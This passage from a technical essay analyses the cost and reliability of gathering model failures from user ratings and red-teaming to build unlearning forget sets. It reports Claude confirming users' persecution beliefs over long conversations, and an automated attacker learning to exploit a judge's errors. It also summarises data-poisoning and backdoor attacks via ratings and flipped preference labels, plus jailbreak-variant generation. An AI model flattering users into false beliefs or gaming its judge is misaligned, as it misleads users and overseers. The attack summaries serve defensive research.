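The failure rate in the first row is close to the one Yao and colleagues found in models without alignment training. At that rate, a developer could use the flagged answers almost as they are. At 0.1%, a person would have to check about 12 flags to find one real failure, because the number of real failures falls while the number of good answers flagged by mistake hardly changes. For a well-trained model, checking the flags could therefore easily cost more than the search.

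The calculation also assumes that the judge's error rate stays the same, which is unlikely when an attacker learns from its scores. A wrongly flagged answer gives the attacker the same reward as a real failure, so training can lead it towards prompts whose answers the judge misclassifies. Beutel and colleagues warn of this risk, and some of the 196 finds against Llama 2 may illustrate it. In one, the model was asked what a child can do for a parent and replied that children can't provide any support. In another, it denied that college football was a real activity. The judge rated these answers 85% and 51% likely to be toxic. Both are false, so they might belong in a forget set for falsehoods, but few people would call the one about football toxic.

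Samvelyan and colleagues reduced the risk by having their judge compare two answers rather than score each one. They argue that such comparisons agree better with people's judgments, and that an attacker can reach the maximum numerical score, after which the score can't be used to identify a better prompt. They also measured the final success rate with GPT-4, which they hadn't used in the search. A separate judge can catch errors by the first judge that the attacker has learned to exploit, though it may miss errors that both judges make.

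## What each source finds, what it misses and what it costs

Even a failure that a judge has correctly confirmed may be of little use, because the developer may already have fifty like it. The cost of a useful negative example should therefore include the attempts that found nothing, the mistaken reports and the duplicates. Sources also differ in which failures they reveal, so the cheapest one may never supply the examples a developer most needs.

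### The cost of one usable example

Let $a$ be what the developer pays for one attempt or report, $r$ the cost of reviewing it, $v$ the share that prove valid, and $u$ the share of the valid ones that are new. The yield is $v \times u$, and one usable negative example costs

$$C = \frac{a + r}{v\,u}.$$

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) rates an automated system by the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time. To judge whether a find is new, the researchers compare it with their starting prompts, public benchmarks and known kinds of attack. A developer building a forget set would also compare it with the examples already in the set.

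The table applies the formula to a stream of thumbs-downs and to a red-team campaign. The campaign's cost per attempt and success rate come from Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study of crowdworkers. The other inputs are assumptions, including a review time of three minutes at $20 an hour.

| | Thumbs-downs | Red-team campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one report or attempt ($a$) | $0 (assumed) | $1.54 |
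| Cost of review ($r$) | $1.00 (assumed) | $1.00 (assumed) |
| Share that are valid ($v$) | 50% (assumed) | 35% |
| Share of valid ones that are new ($u$) | 20% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Yield | 10% | 17.5% |
| Cost of one usable example ($C$) | $10.00 | $14.51 |

Thumbs-downs are free to receive, but on these figures using them saves less than a third of the price, because someone still has to read ten to get one usable example. If most reports describe a well-known bug and only 2% of valid reports are new, the cost of a usable example rises to $100. Software that groups similar reports before anyone reads them would reduce that cost.

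The red-team figure is just as sensitive. A team that reviews only the attempts workers rated as successful would pay about $10.80, but would miss failures the workers didn't recognise. After several rounds of correction, making the attempts becomes the main expense. Redwood's contractors, working without software, needed 44 minutes to find a failure in the final filter. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $31 per usable example if half the failures they find are new.

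The number of examples a source can supply matters as well as their price. The Google programmers who rated 0.6% of answers produced about 200 ratings in nine weeks. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down and 10% of them had been usable, that would have given only 20 examples. A red team can find more examples by working longer.

The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as building a feedback form or testing software. A company with millions of users can spread these over many more examples than a small developer can.

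### What a good answer costs

The same formula gives the cost of the human-written answers that Yao and colleagues considered expensive, if $a$ is the writer's pay and the yield is the share of answers that pass review. Suppose a writer earns $20 an hour and takes 20 minutes per answer, a reviewer spends three minutes checking it, and 90% of answers pass. Each accepted answer costs about $8.50, slightly less than either kind of negative example in the table. All of these values are assumed, and if the writer needed 40 minutes, the written answers would cost more than both kinds of negative example.

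The 2023 claim looks stronger in specialist subjects, where experts may have to write the answers, but the negative examples need expert review too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped revise how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, some of them by writing ideal answers. At an assumed $150 an hour, an answer that takes half an hour to write and five minutes to review costs about $97 if 90% pass. At the same rate, a five-minute review of a thumbs-down costs $12.50, so a usable negative example costs $125 if 10% of those reviewed are usable.

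Model-written answers cost almost nothing to produce. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives OpenAI's price for one of its GPT-3.5 models as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens of output, so a 500-token answer cost a tenth of a cent in 2023, the year of Yao and colleagues' claim. With the same $1 review and 90% pass rate, an accepted answer costs about $1.11, roughly a ninth of the price of a negative example from thumbs-downs.

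The 2023 cost argument, which assumed a developer without such a model, is therefore much weaker today.

Developers can also generate the material for unlearning. *LUNE* (2025) describes a method whose "negative examples" are invented statements that contradict a fact, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". These are meant to replace what the model knows, so they are closer to positive examples in Yao and colleagues' sense. The method still ends with a check that each statement contradicts the fact without introducing other false information.

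There is still a good argument for collecting real failures. A model learns little from a well-written answer to a question it already handles well. The developer needs prompts that the model gets wrong, and a negative example supplies one. A model can then write a better answer to that prompt for a fraction of a cent. Finding the failure is the expensive step, and the developer can use each one to train on negative examples, positive examples or both.

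### Four kinds of failure

An average price is little help in judging a source that rarely finds the kind of failure in question. The table shows which of the four kinds of failure users and red teams are likely to find. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Kind of failure | Users tend to report | Red teams tend to find | Both tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
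| Harmful | Insults and other content they didn't want | Harms that their instructions cover | Harm that builds up in a friendly conversation |
| False | Errors they can check, such as code that fails | Claims that their judge can recognise as false | Convincing errors on specialised subjects |
| Private data | Details about themselves that they happen to see | Text that software can match with a known source | Details about strangers, with no source to match |
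| Policy breach | Rules that get in their way | Breaches of rules they have read | Breaches of unclear or recently changed rules |

False statements are difficult for both sources. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes an early automated search for false text that concentrated on claims contradicted by common knowledge. A judge can recognise these claims fairly easily, but so can many users. Both would probably miss a plausible but wrong drug dose, unless the developer hires someone who knows the correct one.

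Red teams are a better source than user reports for examples of dangerous help that the user wanted, because testers ask for it on purpose. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, treats that intent as the difference between red-teaming and innocuous use. The intent also limits what testers find. A tester trying to extract a weapon recipe does not write like a lonely person looking for reassurance, so will not discover how the model treats that person after fifty messages.

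User reports can miss leaks of private data because the person harmed is usually not in the conversation. A user who sees a stranger's phone number may not know whether it is real, and the stranger doesn't know that the conversation took place. User reports can also miss policy breaches, because few users have read the policy. A reviewer who knows the rules can find breaches that the user didn't notice.

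### Harmful conversations that users liked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of harm that neither user reports nor red-teaming is likely to catch. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things about the world, hand their moral judgments to the model, or let it make personal decisions for them. They call this disempowerment potential. A transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards, so it can rarely confirm that the harm occurred.

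One study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed the irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe rating was for potential to distort users' beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these, Claude confirmed users' claims of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy.

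A reviewer would need to read about 1,300 randomly chosen conversations to find one such case. At the assumed $1 each, that is $1,300, but these conversations are long, so the real cost would be higher. Choosing by topic would help, since moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The small model used as a filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test.

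Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to follow changes from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose but stayed below 10%. The researchers warn that rated conversations differ from general traffic and may contain more problems. The mix of reported problems can also change as models improve. When models make fewer basic mistakes, users report fewer of them, and other failures make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common in use.

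The ratings are a bigger problem for anyone who collects negative examples from them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment, even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when conversations showed signs of users acting or judging something against their own values, and those users often expressed regret.

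A collection of thumbs-downs would therefore contain relatively few of these conversations, and a developer who treated thumbs-ups as positive examples would train the model to produce more of them. The evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct the problem. For each of 360 invented prompts, they used the model to select the best of up to 32 answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the full set, which suggests that the model did not favour disempowering answers, as users appeared to, but did not filter them out.

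### What a privacy test cost in 2023

Nasr and colleagues tested how much text from their training data language models would repeat word for word. Their ChatGPT results come from a 2023 GPT-3.5 model and are weak evidence about current models, but they are still a useful example of cost and yield.

The researchers spent $200 on queries and obtained more than 10,000 unique passages of training text, at about two cents each. They confirmed that the passages were copies by comparing the model's outputs with nine terabytes of public text. Checking all the models in the study took three weeks on one large computer. Assuming the computer cost $10 an hour, checking would have cost about $5,000, or 25 times as much as the queries, bringing the total to only about 52 cents per passage.

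Most of those passages, such as website code, copyright notices and lists of countries, were not privacy failures. The researchers found personal details of dozens of people, so an example of a real leak cost far more than 52 cents. The test also produced paragraphs from novels and complete poems, which a developer might use as examples of copyright breaches.

User reports would have revealed very little of this copying. In ordinary testing, only 0.02% of the model's output was long copied passages. The researchers note that someone could have concluded from this that alignment training had solved the problem. Their specialised test produced copied text about 150 times as often as ordinary testing did. They told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing.

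### Rare conversations

OpenAI's figures for conversations about acute distress illustrate the effect of very rare cases on sampling. The company estimates how many of its weekly users, and how many of their messages, show possible signs of each problem.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
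| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures use slightly different definitions, since the one for messages also includes implicit signs. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.07% is over 560,000 people a week.

These percentages measure how often users show signs of distress, not how often the model answers them badly. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain, on average, one with signs of psychosis or mania, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If we assume that the model answers one in ten such messages badly, a reviewer would find an average of one failure per 100,000 messages, which would cost $100,000 at $1 per message.

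A classifier can narrow the search, but its false alarms add to the review work and distort the estimates. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and the classifier wrongly flags another 0.01%, the reported figure is double the true rate.

Reviewers also sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. Clinicians who scored the model's answers agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so the share of valid examples, $v$, depends partly on who reviews them.

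OpenAI tests its models on conversations they are likely to handle badly. On a set of more than 1,000 about mental health, an automatic grader judged 27% of an earlier GPT-5 model's answers acceptable, and 92% of the updated model's. The earlier model would have supplied more than 700 candidate negative examples from this one test. Such tests find failures with little effort, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because the company built the tests around cases its models were already getting wrong.

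### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a developer checks $n$ randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test finds no failures, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies it to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. No failures in 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

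A model can pass a test and still fail on many other prompts. If it fails on average once in 1,000 prompts, it has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 300,000 if the model fails once in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Writers produce many of them by varying one template, so a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

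$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 2,100 prompts carry about as much information as 618 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.14% to about 0.49%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation.

A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or answers. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the published numbers can't be used to work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

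Red-team prompts are also not a random sample of what users ask. Kaur found that the prompts in two public test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries from a public collection of chats. Those chats come mostly from ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble real attacks. But without evidence that they do, a red-team test that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

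A skilled campaign that finds nothing can still be informative. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers those odds by only a third. To know which case applies, a developer would have to try the same procedure on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. A hundred connected attempts by one expert count as a single trial, because each depends on the last.

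### Estimating the unseen from overlap

When two sources have found failures, the overlap between them gives some idea of how many remain. Nasr and colleagues explain this method, known as capture–recapture, with fish. A researcher catches, marks and releases $N$ fish, later catches $K$, and finds that $L$ of these have marks. The lake then holds an estimated $NK/L$ fish.

Suppose users have reported 200 distinct failures and a red team has found 150, with 30 on both lists. The red team found 15% of the failures that users reported. If it also found 15% of all failures, there are 1,000 in total ($200 \times 150 / 30$). The two lists together contain 320, so 680 are still undiscovered.

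This works only if being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. The next table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 real failures. In the first, 200 failures are obvious and 800 are obscure, and each source finds 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the obscure ones. In the second, there are 500 quality problems and 500 harmful answers. Users find 60% of the quality problems and 2% of the harmful answers, while the red team finds 2% of the quality problems and 60% of the harmful answers.

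| | Found by each source | Found by both | Estimated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources find the obvious failures | 200 | 130 | 308 | 1,000 |
| Each source has its own speciality | 310 | 12 | 8,008 | 1,000 |

In the first case, the developer has found 270 failures and would conclude that only 38 are left, when there are 730. In the second, the estimate is eight times too high. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each source finds a given failure, the estimate is approximately

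$$\hat{N} \approx N \, \frac{\bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2}{\bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)},$$

where $N$ now stands for the real total and the bars mark averages over all failures. The covariance is positive when the same failures are easy for both sources, which makes the estimate too low. It is negative when each source finds what the other misses. Users and red teams probably do both to some degree, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

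In Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-Neo, an open model, one search for memorised passages found 2,417 in a test set and another found 5,010, with 1,799 in common. The formula gives a total of about 6,730, only 1,100 more than the two searches found between them. The true number is probably higher, because passages that occur many times in the training data are easier for both searches to find.

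Sorting the failures by difficulty can help. In the first invented case, applying the formula separately to the obvious and obscure failures gives the correct totals of 200 and 800. But the estimate of 800 depends on only two failures that both sources found. If they had happened to share only one, the estimate would have been 1,600.

### How many reports will be new

A different method needs only one source, if the developer counts repeated reports. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes it for ordinary software. If $n$ reports include $s$ failures that appear exactly once, the chance that the next report describes an unseen failure is about $s/n$.

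Suppose 1,000 valid reports describe 150 distinct failures, 60 of which appear only once. About 6% (60/1,000) of future valid reports should then describe new failures, which is the value of $u$ in the cost formula. If half of all thumbs-downs are valid and each review costs $1, the next usable example will cost about $33. A developer who deletes duplicates without recording how many there were can't make this calculation.

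The estimate $s/n$ is an upper bound only on average, though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of runs. It was more reliable with larger samples.

In the ChatGPT privacy test, over 93% of the passages appeared only once, so roughly four in five further finds would have been new. This agrees with Nasr and colleagues' estimate that more queries could have extracted over ten times as much. Predicting the total is harder. When they extended the same approach to predict it for GPT-Neo, the estimates were too low unless they already had a great deal of data.

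An estimate of failures based on user reports includes only those that people notice and choose to report. It can fall almost to zero while users continue to give a thumbs-up to conversations that reinforce their false beliefs.

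## From raw reports to a forget set

Even after a judge confirms a failure, the developer must process the record before training on it, because it may contain a stranger's address, repeat earlier reports, or come from someone trying to damage the model. To build a forget set, the developer reproduces each output, checks it, screens out malicious reports, removes personal data, merges duplicates, groups the remaining examples, and chooses which to use. The developer may also add variants, and needs a retain set of similar requests that the model should still answer.

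### Reproducing and checking a report

An engineer first reruns the reported prompt on the same model version, with the earlier conversation included. One attempt proves little. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault in OLMo 2, an open model from AllenAI, by sampling 100 answers to each of 120 prompts. About 7.6% of the answers were harmful. If every prompt produced harmful answers at that rate, an engineer who tried one prompt ten times would have a 45% chance of seeing none. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 38 attempts.

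A report can be true even if the output never reappears. The failure may be rare, or it may have depended on something missing from the record, such as a web page the model had read. A newer version of the model may also have fixed it, in which case the example belongs in a test set.

A judge then compares the output with the written policy or the facts. Recording which version of the rule the output broke lets the developer withdraw the example if the rule changes. False statements need a source and a date, since an answer that names a country's prime minister can be right one month and wrong the next. The judge should assess the output, not the user's annoyance, because people also complain about justified refusals.

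### Finding unreliable users

Checking every report by hand is expensive, so a developer may want to know which users it can trust. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a study from Meta, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to identify them. In their benchmark, users submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learns from the labels. The researchers simulated these users by assigning them messages that crowdworkers had already labelled, then corrupting some of the labels. Half the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were trolls. Each training set had only about 200 messages, roughly ten per user.

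The researchers tested six defences. Three of them consider each message separately:

- **Reverse labels.** A model trained on other messages predicts the label. If its prediction disagrees with the user's label, the developer reverses the label.
- **Remove messages.** The developer makes the same comparison but deletes the message.
- **Soft bootstrapping.** The developer keeps every message but trains the classifier towards a mixture of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction.

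The other three also use the rest of the user's record. One drops all of a user's messages if too many labels disagree with the predictions. Another does this and then removes suspicious messages from the users who remain. The last gives each message $x$ a combined score,

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U \setminus x),$$

where $f(x)$ measures how well the prediction supports the user's label, $g(U \setminus x)$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The developer removes messages that score below a threshold.

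The table shows the final classifier's error rate in percent. Random guessing would give 50%. "Gaslighting" trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe.

| Defence | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls label at random | Trolls mark all "safe" | Trolls mark all "unsafe" | Gaslighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
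| Reverse labels | 6 | 23 | 11 | 18 | 17 | 29 |
| Remove messages | 5 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 19 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| Drop users | 6 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
| Drop users and messages | 5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Combined score | 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Dropping both users and messages was the best defence, or tied for best, against every kind of troll except gaslighters. But it also removed many correctly labelled messages. Against trolls who reversed most labels, only 54% of the messages it removed had wrong labels.

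None of the defences reduced the error from gaslighting, and most increased it. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these hard messages, so the classifier had no way to learn that they were unsafe.

Ju and colleagues also used conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had released to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 labelled messages, the combined score identified bad messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone. This supports drawing on a user's record, but the test covered bad messages, not false ratings, because these users had not labelled anything.

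Such methods work only if the developer can tell which reports came from the same person. Removing user IDs from feedback, as Anthropic does, would therefore prevent this screening afterward. A developer could screen before removing the IDs, or replace each ID with a random number that links a person's reports without naming them.

### Ratings that plant false information

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone with only prompts and ratings. The researchers simulated the attack rather than trying it on a company's product. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary preference data. They usually used 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker, and trained with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses.

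The researchers first tested the model with multiple-choice questions. It chose a false description of an invented animal 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%, and for insecure computer code it reached 53%. Scores on a short test of general ability hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

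Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack, because its success depended much more on the number of bad examples than on their share. In the financial-news test, 100 bad examples had a statistically significant effect, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ones.

The attack was much weaker in more realistic conditions. People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, and when the researchers asked open questions, the model did not repeat the invented animal or the false news at the usual training size. With 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the model produced the planted content in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than teaching a model a new fact. When they used DPO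 instead of KTO, they report rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call the effects of the two methods comparable, but DPO's effect on multiple-choice questions is far smaller.

Two hundred ratings are also a lot for one person. Nam and colleagues' 372 programmers left about that many in total over nine weeks. Limiting how many examples one account can contribute should therefore help more than collecting more ratings from other people, although an attacker could open more accounts. Commercial systems may already have such safeguards, which Hillel and colleagues could not test.

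The simulated attacker rated false answers as good and true answers as bad, so some of the negative examples in the data were true answers. A developer who put these in a forget set would train the model to stop giving correct answers. Checking each example against the facts would catch the invented animal and the false news, but catching the insecure code would require a reviewer who knows programming.

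Hired data labellers can do more damage than ordinary users. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reversed labels in a set of 42,537 preference pairs to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. They reversed only 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.42 when they picked the pairs for their influence on training and 2.26 when they picked them at random. Picking influential pairs required a model trained on the clean data, which an ordinary user would not have. Attacks without a trigger needed far more reversed pairs. Reversing 25% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, worked about as well as reversing a random 50%. Scattered labelling mistakes are therefore much less dangerous than a targeted attack,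 though they still waste training data.

### Examples that contain private data

Most reports don't need their personal details. An engineer should first reproduce the failure with the original prompt, and can then replace a name or address with an invented one and run the prompt again. If the failure disappears, the detail may have helped to cause it.

Replacing personal details with invented ones does not work when the detail is part of what the model should unlearn. Suppose a model gives out a woman's real phone number. Most training methods need that number to make it less likely. If an engineer replaces it with an invented one, training suppresses the invented number and leaves the real one as likely as before. Similarly, ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, and a forget set aimed at that accusation has to contain his name next to it.

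A forget set for privacy failures is a list of confirmed leaks, so it may be more sensitive than the training data, where the details were scattered. A person who asks a company to erase their phone number may not expect the company to make a new copy of it in order to do so.

The developer can store these examples separately, let very few people read them, and delete them after training. But the developer will need the phone number later to test whether the model has started producing it again. For those tests, the developer could keep only a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the number and used to check whether an output matches it. Phone numbers are short enough that someone could recover one from its fingerprint by trying them all, so the computation would also need a secret key.

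Another option is to train the model on edited examples to refuse requests for private phone numbers in general. This requires no real numbers, but it suppresses such answers without removing the woman's number from the model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) pursues a more direct solution, unlearning without a forget set.

### Merging and grouping

Software can easily find identical reports, but many duplicates describe the same failure in different words. If fifty of these stay in the forget set, that failure gets about fifty times the weight of a failure reported once, and training may push the model too hard on that topic. The developer should merge the duplicates but keep the count to estimate how many future reports will describe new failures.

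Grouping reports by topic or wording can be misleading, since two complaints about medical advice may have unrelated causes. Xiao and Aranguri instead grouped prompts by how training had changed the model's response to them. They compared OLMo 2 before and after DPO training. For each prompt, they ran the old answer and the new answer through the earlier version and recorded its average activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The difference between the two averages is a vector that represents the change in behaviour:

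$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(p, r_1) - \bar{a}(p, r_0),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r_0$ the old answer, $r_1$ the new one and $\bar{a}$ the average activation. They computed a similar vector for each pair in the DPO training data by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They then measured how closely each prompt's vector pointed in the same direction as each training pair's, and grouped prompts that matched similar pairs.

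One group contained answers in which the model had started to bold headings, another contained long replies to short greetings, and a third contained harmful requests that the earlier version had refused and the later one answered. The researchers hadn't told the software to look for any of these, but they still had to read the groups to decide which mattered. The method also requires access to the model before and after training, which its developer would normally have.

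### Choosing and weighting examples

A forget set can be accurate and free of duplicates and still do harm, because unlearning some negative examples makes a model worse, as Feng and colleagues found with their groups of 32. A single example changes the model too little to measure directly, so they estimated its benefit as

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\, \nabla J^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_F(x).$$

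Here $J$ is the average reward of the model's answers, $\mathcal{L}_F(x)$ is the loss that unlearning reduces for example $x$, and $\omega$ is the example's weight. Each gradient, marked $\nabla$, points in the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that quantity fastest. Unlearning an example therefore raises the reward if the two gradients point in opposite directions and lowers it if they point the same way.

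Unlearning to Align (U2A) builds the forget set in steps. It first unlearns the examples with the highest estimated benefit, then estimates how much the changed model would benefit from unlearning each remaining example. It adds the best of these to the set, adjusts all the examples' weights and repeats the process. The weights add up to one, and a penalty keeps the number of chosen examples small.

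Feng and colleagues tested U2A on SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, using three unlearning methods with different losses: gradient ascent, GradDiff and negative preference optimization (NPO). The table gives the reward (higher is better) and one of their four measures of attack success (lower is better).

| Method | Llama 2 reward | Llama 2 attack success | Llama 3.1 reward | Llama 3.1 attack success |
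|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −20.4 | 83.7% | −19.8 | 84.8% |
| Gradient ascent, all examples | −19.1 | 79.2% | −18.0 | 82.9% |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −16.0 | 11.2% | −7.6 | 16.2% |
| GradDiff, all examples | −19.5 | 81.5% | −18.5 | 82.9% |
| GradDiff with U2A | −15.8 | 8.9% | −12.6 | 10.3% |
| NPO, all examples | −20.0 | 84.0% | −18.0 | 86.0% |
| NPO with U2A | −19.6 | 83.1% | −13.8 | 69.8% |

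Unlearning all the examples hardly reduced attack success with any method. Selecting and weighting the examples helped gradient ascent and GradDiff a great deal, but barely helped NPO on Llama 2. On Llama 3.1, NPO improved moderately on this measure but got worse on another of the four, from 13.1% to 23.3%. A good choice of examples therefore can't make up for an unlearning method that has little effect on the model.

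Some of the improvement may have come from damage to the model's general writing, since a model that writes less coherent text will also give fewer useful answers to harmful requests. After training with GradDiff with U2A, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.5 to 14.6 on Llama 2 and from 7.6 to 21.9 on Llama 3.1.

In a test on another dataset, UltraFeedback, examples with a high estimated benefit worked better than the same number of random ones. Adding many examples with almost no estimated benefit did not help and sometimes slightly reduced the reward. A developer with thousands of valid reports may therefore do better by training on a small part of them.

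U2A also weakens the argument that negative examples save money. A developer needs a reward model to estimate an example's benefit, and that model is one of the costs of RLHF that unlearning was supposed to avoid. A developer could use a public reward model, but the scores from a general one may not reflect the developer's own policy or the facts in a specialised field.

### Making variants of a single case

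A developer may have only one or two examples of a new kind of failure. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how useful one example can be if a language model writes others like it. For each of six known families of jailbreak, they showed a model a successful prompt and asked it to write prompts in the same style about other harmful requests, up to 1,000 in all. They then gave the generated prompts to five defences.

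The best defence was a filter that checks requests before they reach the chatbot, trained on the variants and a set of harmless prompts. After the researchers observed one example from each family, the filter reduced the success of similar attacks by 99.6% on average across three chatbots. For modified versions of the attacks, which were not in the filter's training data, the reduction was 93.6%.

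The variants accounted for much of this. About 12% of the test attacks succeeded when the filter trained only on copies of the original examples, but only about 1.3% did when it had 1,000 variants for each family. The number of variants mattered more than the model that generated them, since variants from the strongest model lowered the success rate by only about 40% compared with those from the weakest.

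These results concern a filter, which can learn from prompts alone. A variant becomes a negative example only after the developer has run it on the target model and a judge has confirmed that the output is bad. Some variants will get an acceptable answer and don't belong in the forget set. At the $1 per item assumed earlier, checking 1,000 variants by hand would cost $1,000. Variants repeat the original failure in other forms, so they help training generalise but don't add to the distinct failures the developer has found.

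### Building the retain set

If a forget set contains only questions about revenge, the model may learn to avoid the whole subject. The retain set should include similar requests with good answers, such as how to tell a friend she has been hurtful, or why Hamlet delays his revenge. For a privacy failure, it could include requests for a company's public phone number. For a false claim about China's population, it could include correct answers to other questions about China.

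A judge should also check the answers in the retain set. If one of them contains the same failure as the forget set and goes undetected, one part of the training will preserve the output that another part suppresses.

The choice of harmless requests also matters for testing. Peng and colleagues' filter rejected very few harmless requests, but it had trained on ones from WildChat, the same public collection they used for the test, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the result. The version of WildChat they used also excluded messages that automatic tools had marked as inappropriate, which probably removed many of the acceptable requests that look most like harmful ones. A developer needs those borderline requests in the retain set and others from a different source for the test.

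### Tracing a failure to its training data

If the developer can find the training data that caused a failure, it can delete that data and train again.

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the source of harmful answers from OLMo 2 in its training data. The model complied with some harmful requests under a condition that ordinary users often create but standard safety tests missed. The researchers averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts that produced this fault, then ranked all 378,341 DPO training pairs by how closely their vectors matched the average. The highest-ranked pairs were consistently mislabelled, with an answer that complied with a harmful request preferred over one that refused. AllenAI had used GPT-4o to grade the answers when it built the dataset, so GPT-4o's grading errors had become part of the training data.

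The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training. The first row of the table is the original model.

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% |
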